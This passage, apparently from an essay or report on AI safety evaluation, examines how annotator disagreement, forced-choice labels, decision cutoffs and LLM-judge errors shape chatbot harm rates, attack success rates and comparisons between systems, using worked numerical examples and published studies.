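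The experts' labels are also an unreliable standard for judging deflection. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a user asks a demeaning question about Asian people's bodies. The chatbot deflects by saying it may not be the best one to ask, then asks why the user is asking. Of 104 annotators, 70 marked this reply safe, but the experts marked it unsafe, so the experts evidently didn't always accept such replies.

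Oesterling and colleagues also appear to have used all 123 annotators, including the 19 excluded from the original analysis, some of whom had given every conversation the same label. The inferred rules are meant to reproduce each annotator's composite label, so two people's rules may differ because one was worried about bias and the other about medical advice. The annotators' separate answers in DICES would show such differences more directly than the inferred rules.

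To look for differences in values, the researchers took the majority vote within each demographic group and fitted rules to those votes. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied with kind remarks about nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College-educated annotators objected to a reply that seemed to recommend tea for a cough, but those with a high school education or less did not.

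Most groups had distinctive rules that picked out conversations their own majority found unsafe but the overall majority found safe. A dataset with only the overall vote would have omitted those objections. The objections are in the data regardless of the rules, which are less certain as explanations. The rule that picked out the tea exchange required false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action and a model refusing to comply. But the exchange had little to do with coordinated misinformation, and the chatbot recommended a remedy rather than refusing. With many concepts to combine and only 350 conversations, a rule can fit an exchange by chance.

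The list of concepts limits the explanations too. Language models suggested many of the concepts, and the researchers decided which to keep. If an annotator dislikes a condescending tone and the list has no such concept, the fitted rule will include whatever listed concepts accompany condescension. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

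Even a complete list of concepts would not always distinguish the causes of disagreement. In another DICES exchange that Wang and colleagues report, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Among Black annotators, 71% rated the reply unsafe, compared with 44% of white annotators. The gap may come from different values, or some annotators may not have known the history behind the phrase and might change their answers if it were explained. The percentages are also imprecise because each group had only about two dozen members.

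Oesterling and colleagues admit that unclear rules and differing values are especially hard to tell apart. A guideline stating that a chatbot may change the subject would remove the ambiguity in the wine example, but it would also favor the judgment of the 60 annotators over that of the 40. Builders who add such a guideline are deciding whose view counts, though they may think of it as an editorial correction.

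### What annotators write in their comments

Optional comments show more directly what annotators were thinking. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,372 comments on AI-generated images. The 637 annotators came from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each saw about 50 of 1,000 images with their prompts and judged whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent.

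These categories left out several things that annotators cared about. Many commented on the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. Some pointed out that a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. Oesterling and colleagues would probably have classed a label based on the prompt as an operational failure. But the annotators who wrote such comments had noticed the difference between prompt and image. The form had no separate place to record it, so the remedy for them would be a second label rather than more training.

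Image quality also affected judgments of harm. One annotator dismissed a distorted face as a technical flaw, while another took distortion in another picture as a sign of pain. Of the annotators' 233 mentions of fear, nearly half concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had not found harmful. Nudity sometimes seemed to distract annotators from stereotypes in the same picture.

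The annotators also rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every ethnic group expected others to find the images more harmful, but the gap varied. White annotators' ratings averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, compared with 1.09 and 1.23 among Black annotators. If annotators have to judge whether something is "harmful" without being told whose harm to consider, two people with identical views may give different answers.

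The comments are not a representative sample of annotators' thoughts. A third of the annotators wrote none, and the 90 who each wrote more than 20 must have supplied at least 35% of the total. Some of what the comments describe also does not belong in a safety label, because a picture can frighten people without harming them, and distorted faces have no close equivalent in a text conversation. The researchers propose using comments to supplement policy-based evaluation, not replace it.

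One of their examples shows a problem with a proposal by Oesterling and colleagues, who suggest protecting minority views by adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's. A classifier would then flag anything that some group finds harmful. In that example, an image whose prompt involved a racial slur, all the non-Black annotators chose "unsafe" and all the Black annotators chose "safe". Because the fitted rules can only add objections, the combined classifier would overrule the Black annotators in such a case.

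### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a disagreement counts as a mistake depends on what the dataset builders asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of request. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey.

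A 60-40 split on a prescriptive task means some annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case, and the builders should find out which. On a descriptive task, the split may be what the builders wanted to learn, and a majority vote would discard it. Careless answers are harder to catch on a descriptive task, however, because the builders have no correct answer to compare them with, and a low kappa may show only that people's views differ.

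Röttger and colleagues argue that most builders choose neither approach, so their labels neither apply one view consistently nor survey many views properly. Asking about criteria isn't enough to make a task prescriptive. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled 200 Twitter posts, and agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for larger groups. Agreement was 0.20 among people who gave their personal feelings, 0.15 among those who applied a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those who had detailed guidelines. The first two groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed on. People with only a short definition apparently fell back on their own opinions.

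DICES mixes the two approaches. Its builders recruited annotators for their varied perspectives, then asked them about breaches of company policy, among other things. Wang and colleagues compared this crowd with the experts and found that both groups reported breaches of policy-specific guidelines at similar rates, but largely for different conversations. Their answers had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content. This supports using the experts rather than the crowd to measure compliance.

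### Compliance with a policy or judgments of harm

This distinction doesn't settle what a safety label should record. One option is compliance with a written policy. Someone has to decide how a filter behaves, and written guidelines let outsiders read and challenge that decision. Crowd judgments depend on who took part and usually come without reasons. A policy can also protect people whom a crowd would outvote. For example, if the guidelines list a slur that few annotators would recognize on their own, trained annotators can catch it.

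Policy labels are also easier to correct. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a paper on prescriptive annotation, points out that annotators normally keep no record of which guidelines they relied on, and proposes recording the guidelines that apply to each item along with its label. Builders could then see when two annotators had answered different questions because they relied on different guidelines. If the annotators cited the same guideline and still disagreed, the builders would know which passage to examine. These records would provide some of the evidence that Annotator Policy Models try to reconstruct.

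The other answer is that a safety label should record people's judgments of harm, because most claims about safety aren't about compliance. Suppose a company's chatbot often changes the subject when users make racist remarks. The company could lower its reported rate of harm by declaring such replies acceptable, without making any user better off. Policy labels can't reveal this because they measure only whether replies comply with the policy. A policy can also forbid things that few people would consider harmful. In DICES, the experts marked a cheerful conversation about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, although the legality of fireworks varies between American states.

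This objection applies even when trained annotators agree closely. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programs by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting annotators to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. That might suit someone counting physical injuries, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what viewers find violent.

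Judgments of harm have their own validity problems, starting with which question people are asked. Kraus and Kroll were choosing between two filters for a company chatbot. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people whether each one required a subjective or value-based response. Respondents said yes to most of them, so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter filter. But someone can think a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it. The survey would have been better evidence if it had asked whether the chatbot should refuse.

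Labels based on a policy suit a developer training or testing a filter to enforce that policy, but a claim that a chatbot seldom offends or hurts people needs evidence from the people it might affect.

Collecting both kinds of label for the same replies would also let developers check the policy itself. If trained annotators agree that the policy permits a reply but many users still find it harmful, training the annotators further won't resolve the conflict, and the developer has to decide whether to change the policy.

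## Forcing a yes-or-no answer on ambiguous cases

A single annotator can find both "yes" and "no" reasonable for the same exchange. Suppose a user tells a terrible pun and the chatbot replies, "You absolute idiot, I love it." An annotator might think the reply is toxic if the guidelines cover every insult, but not if they cover only hostile ones. The form accepts one answer, so the annotator picks one, and nobody who uses the dataset can tell that the other seemed just as reasonable. This information is lost before any labels are combined, so it would be lost even if the dataset had only one annotator.

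Disagreement between annotators is a separate matter from whether each annotator finds a case ambiguous. Two people who find both answers reasonable may choose different labels, which looks like disagreement although neither thinks the other is wrong. Two others may appear to agree completely because both chose "not toxic", even if one was certain and the other chose arbitrarily.

*ToxiREX* (2026), which describes a dataset of toxic comments in context, gives some idea of how often apparent disagreement is of this kind. Its annotators reviewed their differences and marked a case "orthogonal" if they accepted the other answers as equally correct. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal cases as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Part of that increase comes from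 the corrections, and annotators may be generous when they review a colleague's answer.

### Forced choice and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where an annotator could reasonably give more than one answer. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, names two causes: ambiguity, where the annotator lacks context, and vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. The role-play about poisonous gas can involve both, since the user's purpose is unknown and the guidelines may not cover failed attempts.

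Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of asking annotators for labels. Under forced choice, an annotator selects exactly one option. Under the alternative, the annotator selects every option that could reasonably apply, and these selections form a response set. A question about toxicity has three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", and both. A task is underspecified if annotators can find several options reasonable but have no instructions for what to do in that case. An ordinary yes-or-no form is underspecified because an annotator who finds both answers reasonable has no way to record that.

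A short equation connects the two kinds of answer:

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) lists the share of annotators who hold each response set. The table F gives the probability that an annotator with a given response set picks each option when allowed only one. O, the ordinary soft label, is the resulting share of forced-choice answers for each option.

Suppose that annotators judge one reply as follows:

| Options the annotator finds reasonable | Share of annotators (θ) | Chance of picking "toxic" | Chance of picking "not toxic" |
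|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 40% | 25% | 75% |

The forced-choice answers are then:

O(toxic) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4

O(not toxic) = 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6

The majority label is "not toxic", although 70% of the annotators find "toxic" reasonable. That doesn't show that the reply is toxic, because 70% also find "not toxic" reasonable. The 60-40 split makes the annotators look divided into two camps, even though each label is acceptable to most of them.

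Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover θ from O only if the task is fully specified. In the example, the 40-60 split could also come from a population in which 40% accept only "toxic" and 60% accept only "not toxic", or from one in which everybody accepts both and picks "toxic" 40% of the time. The share who find "toxic" reasonable is 40% in the first population and 100% in the second. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't narrow that range, because each would still give only one answer even if they accepted both.

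The missing quantity is the share of people who picked "not toxic" but would also have accepted "toxic". If β (beta) stands for that share, then

share who find "toxic" reasonable = O(toxic) + β × O(not toxic)

In the example, half of those who picked "not toxic" accept both answers, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

### Choosing a judge by forced-choice labels

The lost information matters when developers replace human annotators with a language model as judge. They usually try several models on a sample that people have labeled and adopt the one that agrees best with those labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this procedure finds the best judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. One task covered the toxicity of online comments, and the others covered properties such as the fluency of a summary or whether one sentence follows from another.

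Guerdan and colleagues had each model rate each item repeatedly, sometimes asking it to choose one option and sometimes asking for every reasonable option. They then used different agreement statistics to select judges, and tested how well those judges decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the sets of reasonable options. In an example from the documentation for the researchers' code, the forced-choice method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth. Such errors occur mainly because models differ from one another, and therefore from people, in which option they pick when several seem reasonable.

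The 31% figure is a worst case, and on some tasks both methods chose the same judge. In simulations, forced-choice agreement worked about as well as the alternative when people and judges tended toward the same answer on ambiguous items.

A bigger reservation is that nobody collected response sets from people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by assuming a range of β values taken from the models' behavior. Their result therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead if people were ambivalent about as often as these models, but not how often people are ambivalent.

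They also assumed that β is the same for every item in a task, which is implausible for easy items. If every annotator marks a cake recipe "not toxic", the formula gives 0 + β × 1, so a β of 0.3 would mean that 30% of people find it reasonable to call the recipe toxic. The problem is smaller in the toxicity data because the researchers picked comments on which annotators disagreed. It would be serious in ordinary chatbot logs, where most exchanges are plainly harmless.

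Even without those assumptions, a judge can match every label and still misestimate how common toxicity is. If 100 of 1,000 replies are clearly toxic, 700 are clearly not, and 200 are ambiguous in the same way as the worked example, the majority labels mark 100 replies as toxic.

| | Agreement with majority labels | Estimated toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A calls the ambiguous replies "not toxic" | 100% | 10% |
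| Judge B calls the ambiguous replies "toxic" | 80% | 30% |

If the developer wants to know the share of replies that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it is 30%. Judge B's estimate is exactly right and Judge A's is 20 percentage points too low, but a developer who chooses a judge by agreement rate will adopt Judge A. Judge A is the better choice only if the developer wants to know what most people would say when forced to choose yes or no. An attack success rate also estimates how common something is, so it can be wrong in the same way.

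An earlier version of the paper tested eight models. On the summary-fluency task, the judge that best matched the distribution of people's forced-choice answers misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the least biased judge did. Guerdan and colleagues assumed here that human annotators never found both answers reasonable, so the wrong ranking came only from cases where the models would accept both.

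### The cutoff as a policy choice

Response sets don't produce a yes-or-no label by themselves. Someone has to decide what share of annotators must find "toxic" reasonable before a reply counts as toxic, and Guerdan and colleagues leave this cutoff, which they write as τ (tau), to whoever uses the judge. Ordinary soft labels require the same decision. In this invented set of 1,000 replies, only the cutoff changes:

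| Number of replies | Soft label for "toxic" | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 120 | 0.40 | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| 80 | 0.60 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
| 100 | 0.90 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| **Rate of harm** | | **30%** | **18%** | **10%** |

The highest rate is three times the lowest, even though the chatbot and the annotators are the same. A majority vote uses a cutoff of 0.5, which many people have probably never thought of as a choice when they use this method.

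A simple calculation shows when 0.5 is the right choice. Let s be the chance that a reply would harm the person who reads it, m the cost of letting a harmful reply through and b the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when s × m is greater than (1 − s) × b, that is, when

s > b / (b + m)

If letting harm through and blocking something harmless are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If letting harm through is seven-thirds as bad as blocking something harmless, the cutoff is 0.3, and if the ratio is reversed, it is 0.7. A homework helper for children might reasonably use 0.3, and a writing tool for crime novelists 0.7. The soft label only roughly approximates s, because the share of annotators who call a reply toxic isn't the probability that it hurts someone. But a majority vote, which uses a cutoff of 0.5, weights the two mistakes equally, and few operators would accept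 that for instructions on self-harm.

The effect of a cutoff also depends on whether annotators give a forced choice or a response set. Anyone who picks "toxic" when forced would also include it in a response set, so response sets can raise the share for "toxic" but not lower it. The reply in the worked example has a share of 0.4 by forced choice and 0.7 by response set. A developer who switches from forced choice to response sets but keeps a cutoff of 0.5 could report a sudden increase in harm from a chatbot that hasn't changed. The wording of the rule can matter too, because a share of exactly 0.7 is common with ten annotators. At a cutoff of 0.7, such a reply is toxic under the paper's rule but not under the rule in the software's documentation, which requires the share to exceed the cutoff.

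Some filters let the operator decide how to treat some ambiguous content. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat's prompts, the largest version had an F1 score of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On Aegis, another moderation dataset, it had 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The two datasets' labels evidently reflect different thresholds for unsafe content, so neither mode suits both.

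The Qwen team's headline average of 0.900 over seven prompt benchmarks uses the better-scoring mode for each. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival filter for which the team reports only one setting. Operators who know their own policy can reasonably pick the mode that fits it, but they would match the headline figure only if they picked the better mode every time.

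The Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and labeled items "Controversial" when these models contradicted each other. The label therefore doesn't record annotators' response sets either. It marks items close to the models' decision boundary, which may not be the items people hesitate over.

### Ways to keep the ambiguity

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend specifying the task fully, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In the worked example, the answers would then be 30% "yes", 30% "no" and 40% "maybe", with no information lost. This can also save money, because in their simulations one answer per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three answers on an underspecified one. Annotators need to be told when to choose "maybe", because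 an option labelled only "unsure" will also attract people who don't know a slang word or have stopped paying attention.

Builders can instead tell annotators how to break the tie, for example by choosing "toxic" whenever it is one reasonable answer. Forced choice then gives 70% "toxic" directly, which is all a filter with that policy needs. But annotators who were sure and those who were torn now give the same label, so anyone with a different policy has to collect new answers.

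Response sets are more practical than "maybe" options when a question has many possible answers. Three options can combine into seven response sets and five into 31, which is too many to give each combination its own "maybe", but annotators can easily tick several boxes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that ticking both boxes on a yes-or-no question may even take less effort than struggling to choose one, although they say the burden on annotators needs more study.

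For existing forced-choice datasets, they propose collecting about 100 pairs of answers, each made up of one person's forced choice and response set, to estimate β and correct the remaining forced-choice labels. In their experiments, this worked almost as well as having every response set, partly because the constructed annotators had the same β for every item, as the correction assumes. On real data, it would be better to estimate β separately for obvious and borderline items, which would take more than 100 pairs.

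A graded scale, such as the one from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms, lets annotators avoid an all-or-nothing answer, but its scores can conflate ambiguity with severity. A score of 50 might mean that a reply is moderately harmful, or that the annotator can't tell whether it is a harmless joke or a serious threat. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, model judges can also understate severity on scales where higher numbers are worse, perhaps because so much of their training data treats five stars as good.

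Some benchmarks leave out ambiguous cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act when they face risks, had people annotate part of its data, then dropped four samples that had no clear user request and four that allowed several defensible labels. It also dropped other scenarios that had no clear request. It is fair not to mark a system wrong for a defensible answer, and the paper reports what was removed. But scores on the remaining cases provide little evidence of how a system behaves when a request is unclear, which is when users and operators may most need to know.

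### A filter must decide in the end

The obvious objection to all these remedies is that a filter must either allow or block each message, so annotators might as well make that decision in advance.

Many filters, however, can take more than two actions. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety decisions about requests involving images, two annotators chose among "allow", "warn", "review" and "refuse". They initially agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels, and 22% of the labels they agreed on were "warn" or "review". If they could only have chosen "allow" or "refuse", they would have had to misreport those judgments. Extra actions don't remove the indeterminacy, since an annotator may find both "warn" and "review" reasonable, but a wrong guess between those two is probably less serious than one between "allow" and "refuse".

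Annotators don't have to give yes-or-no answers even when a filter can only block or allow. The operator can apply a cutoff to their response sets when the filter is deployed, and change it later without paying for new labels. The case for forced choices is strongest for a company that runs one filter under one settled policy, because it can write the policy's rule for ambiguous cases into the guidelines and collect the labels cheaply. Builders who publish a dataset for others can't do this, because a homework helper and a tool for crime novelists will need opposite answers on the same ambiguous replies.

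## What the labels do to safety scores and comparisons between systems

People outside the field usually see harm rates (the share of responses that a judge marks harmful), attack success rates and accuracy scores for filters, rather than the individual labels from which developers and researchers compute them. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a safety report on a 2025 model, gives an "overall harmless response rate" of 98.76% on requests that violate the company's usage policy. Readers mostly use such numbers to compare systems, and a comparison can mislead them even when the same judge scored both systems.

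### Two conditions for comparing rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It likens them to a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but the researchers counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the old. Those results wouldn't show that the new treatment is better.

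A survival rate and an attack success rate are both estimates of an underlying quantity. An attack success rate estimates α, the probability that an attack succeeds against a system. This probability depends on how researchers define success, which harmful requests they have in mind, and conditions such as the number of tries an attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two values of α would be worth comparing if anyone knew them exactly. *Measurement validity* means that each published rate validly measures its own α.

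Comparisons are often incoherent because researchers apply the "any" rule to repeated attempts, counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeds. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. They judged one response per request for the rival, but for their own method they collected 392 and had the judge assess the most promising one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The two rates estimate different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

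Comparing rates for different harms raises a similar problem. A model may help with hate speech requests more often than with crime requests only because the dataset builders wrote milder requests about hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests are a sample of what users send, because the rates then describe how the system behaves in use.

A composite rate also changes meaning when developers change the mix of test requests. Anthropic had added policy areas to its test since the previous model, so a difference between the 98.76% and a figure from an older report may come from the change in the test. A fair comparison needs both models' responses to the same requests.

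### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

Even a coherent comparison is invalid if the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2024 assessment of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without a jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. For example, one request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

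Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests asked only whether the model *could* do something. For example, one asked whether it could provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents, and Llama 3 responded with a bland template. The policy prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups, and the template was not that kind of material. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly sought a violation.

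Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With ten requests, that means more than eight successes on average, of which at most one could be a clear violation. The number of borderline cases depends on how one reads the policy, but even a strict reader who counted all seven as violations would have to exclude two of the ten requests. A better judge could not fix this failure of content validity.

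### How a judge's errors change a rate

A judge can also distort the results of a well-chosen set of requests. Three quantities determine by how much:

- α is the true share of responses that meet the definition of success, or of harm.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. It is the same as recall.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags.

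Out of N responses, αN are harmful, and the judge flags TPR × αN of them. The other (1 − α)N are harmless, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − α)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that researchers should expect to observe:

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This equals α only if the judge makes no mistakes or its false alarms balance its misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Their figures imply the error rates in the middle rows.

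| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The second system looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is the kind of mistake the judge makes. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because misses and false alarms reduce it equally, whereas a miss lowers the observed rate of harm and a false alarm raises it.

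Judges' errors do vary between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often labeled one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, the choice of judge changed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

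In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm, so the percentages seem to have been swapped.) The researchers then tested other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. When the requests were undisguised, one judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Accuracy on ordinary responses should be much higher, because the sample left out everything the first judge had found safe, including most plain refusals. But the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that a judge's errors are the same for every system.

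False alarms matter most when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content its policies forbid. If the true share is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful content and wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless content will report about 0.19%, and roughly half of what it flags will be harmless. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found much higher false positive rates, from 3% to 90%. If those rates held elsewhere, a completely harmless set of conversations could appear to have a harm rate anywhere from 3% to 90%.

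### One judge and several harms

The formula has a single TPR, but a composite label covers several harms, and a judge may be better at finding some than others. Let aₖ be the share of responses that contain harm k and TPRₖ the share of those that the judge flags. If no response contains more than one harm,

expected observed rate = Σ TPRₖaₖ + FPR × (1 − Σ aₖ)

The judge's TPR for the composite label is then Σ TPRₖaₖ / Σ aₖ. This changes with the mix of harms even if the judge stays the same, as recall does on ToxicChat's composite label. Medical researchers call a similar effect in diagnostic and screening tests the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed among high-risk people typically detects a smaller share of cases in a lower-risk population.

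In an example with invented numbers, system A mostly produces offensive responses and system B mostly produces dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a weapon. The judge catches 90% of offensive responses and 40% of dangerous ones, and never raises a false alarm.

| Share of all responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 9% | 1% |
| Dangerous | 1% | 9% |
| **True composite rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
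| Offensive and flagged | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Dangerous and flagged | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| **Observed composite rate** | **8.5%** | **4.5%** |

System B produces nine times as many dangerous responses as system A, but it looks almost twice as safe because more of its harmful responses are the kind the judge tends to miss.

Real judges also seem to be uneven across topics. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, had three judges assess five models' responses to harmful questions. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of the responses overall, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. But on questions about financial crimes, ShieldGemma flagged only 0.8%, compared with 17.2% for LlamaGuard and 23.0% for WildGuard. On questions about explosives, ShieldGemma flagged more than either of the other judges, at 33.8%.

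These figures are the shares of responses flagged, and the study had no human labels of harmfulness from which to calculate detection rates. But either ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful responses about financial crimes or the other two judges raised many false alarms. ShieldGemma may have flagged fewer responses partly because none of the four policies it applied (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) is specifically about fraud. A chatbot that helped users commit fraud could therefore have a very low measured harm rate with ShieldGemma as the judge.

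Finance was also a weak point for the six general-purpose language models tested in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). The models recognized overt harm such as violence more reliably than they judged advice in regulated fields.

### Improvements that hide a growing harm

Suppose an update to system A reduces offensive responses from 9% to 5% but increases dangerous ones from 1% to 3%. The true composite rate falls from 10% to 8%. The judge misses most of the dangerous responses, so the measured rate falls further, from 8.5% to 5.7%. The developers could truthfully announce that measured harm had fallen by a third, although the system now gives three times as many dangerous responses.

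Separate scores for each harm can reveal changes that an average hides. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* safety report compares a new voice model with its predecessor on six kinds of difficult conversation, with higher scores for safer behavior. The score for illicit behavior rose from 0.74 to 0.97 and the one for self-harm from 0.89 to 0.96, but the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. A simple average of the six would have risen from 0.89 to 0.93. The decline in the emotional reliance score isn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but readers who saw only the average wouldn't know to check it.

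Developers can make the same mistake when they improve a filter. Imagine that 10,000 responses include 900 offensive and 100 dangerous ones:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive responses caught | 630 of 900 (70%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Dangerous responses caught | 70 of 100 (70%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Composite recall | 70% | 87.5% |

The new filter has much better recall on the composite label but lets through 80 dangerous responses instead of 30. Training can push a filter in this direction if every missed positive counts equally, because a one-point gain in recall on offensive responses then counts nine times as much as a one-point gain on dangerous ones. A filter with limited capacity will tend to learn the more common harm first, and its composite score will rise as it does.

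Giving each harm equal weight in an average score stops the most common harm from dominating, but the average can still hide weak categories. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the filter Llama Guard 3 8B had an average F1 of 0.556 over seven categories, with a range of 0.384 to 0.775. Filters of very different sizes scored poorly on the same three categories. The researchers suspect the cause is how those categories are defined, but a developer who saw only the average would have no reason to check the definitions.

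### When a composite rate is still informative

Medical researchers have long combined outcomes such as death and hospital admission into one "composite endpoint", partly because a trial can then reach a conclusion with fewer patients. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes two hypothetical trials of treatments for suicidal thoughts, each with a failure rate of 15%. In the first, 95% of the failures are patients whose suicidal thoughts didn't lessen and 5% are patients who had to go to hospital. In the second, the proportions are reversed, so it would be misleading to call the two treatments equally effective.

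According to *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, composite endpoints are easiest to interpret when their components are similarly important, occur about equally often and respond to treatment in the same way. Otherwise, the most common component may determine the result. The comparable requirements for composite harm rates are a stable mix of harms, similar severity and equal error rates, though not every use needs all three.

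If the mix of harms is stable, it matters less that a judge detects some harms better than others. Suppose two systems both produce nine offensive responses for every dangerous one. The judge in the example would catch 85% of the harmful responses from each, so both observed rates would be too low by the same proportion and the systems would still be ranked correctly.

When systems produce different mixes of harms, their composite rates are comparable only if the harms are similar in severity. Suppose one dangerous response does as much damage as ten offensive ones, and two systems each have a true composite rate of 10%. If system A produces one dangerous and nine offensive responses per 100, it does 19 units of damage. If system B produces nine dangerous and one offensive, it does 91. The judge also needs to detect both harms equally well, or a change in the mix will alter the observed rate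 even when the true rate stays the same.

Whatever the mix of harms, comparing two systems' composite rates requires the judge to have the same error rates for each harm, and the same false positive rate, on both systems. A team that monitors one chatbot from week to week, with the same users, policy and judge, can reasonably treat a jump in the composite rate as a reason to investigate. Rival companies' chatbots are much less likely to meet these conditions because their users, refusal styles and typical failures differ.

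### Correcting a rate afterwards

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can solve the earlier formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

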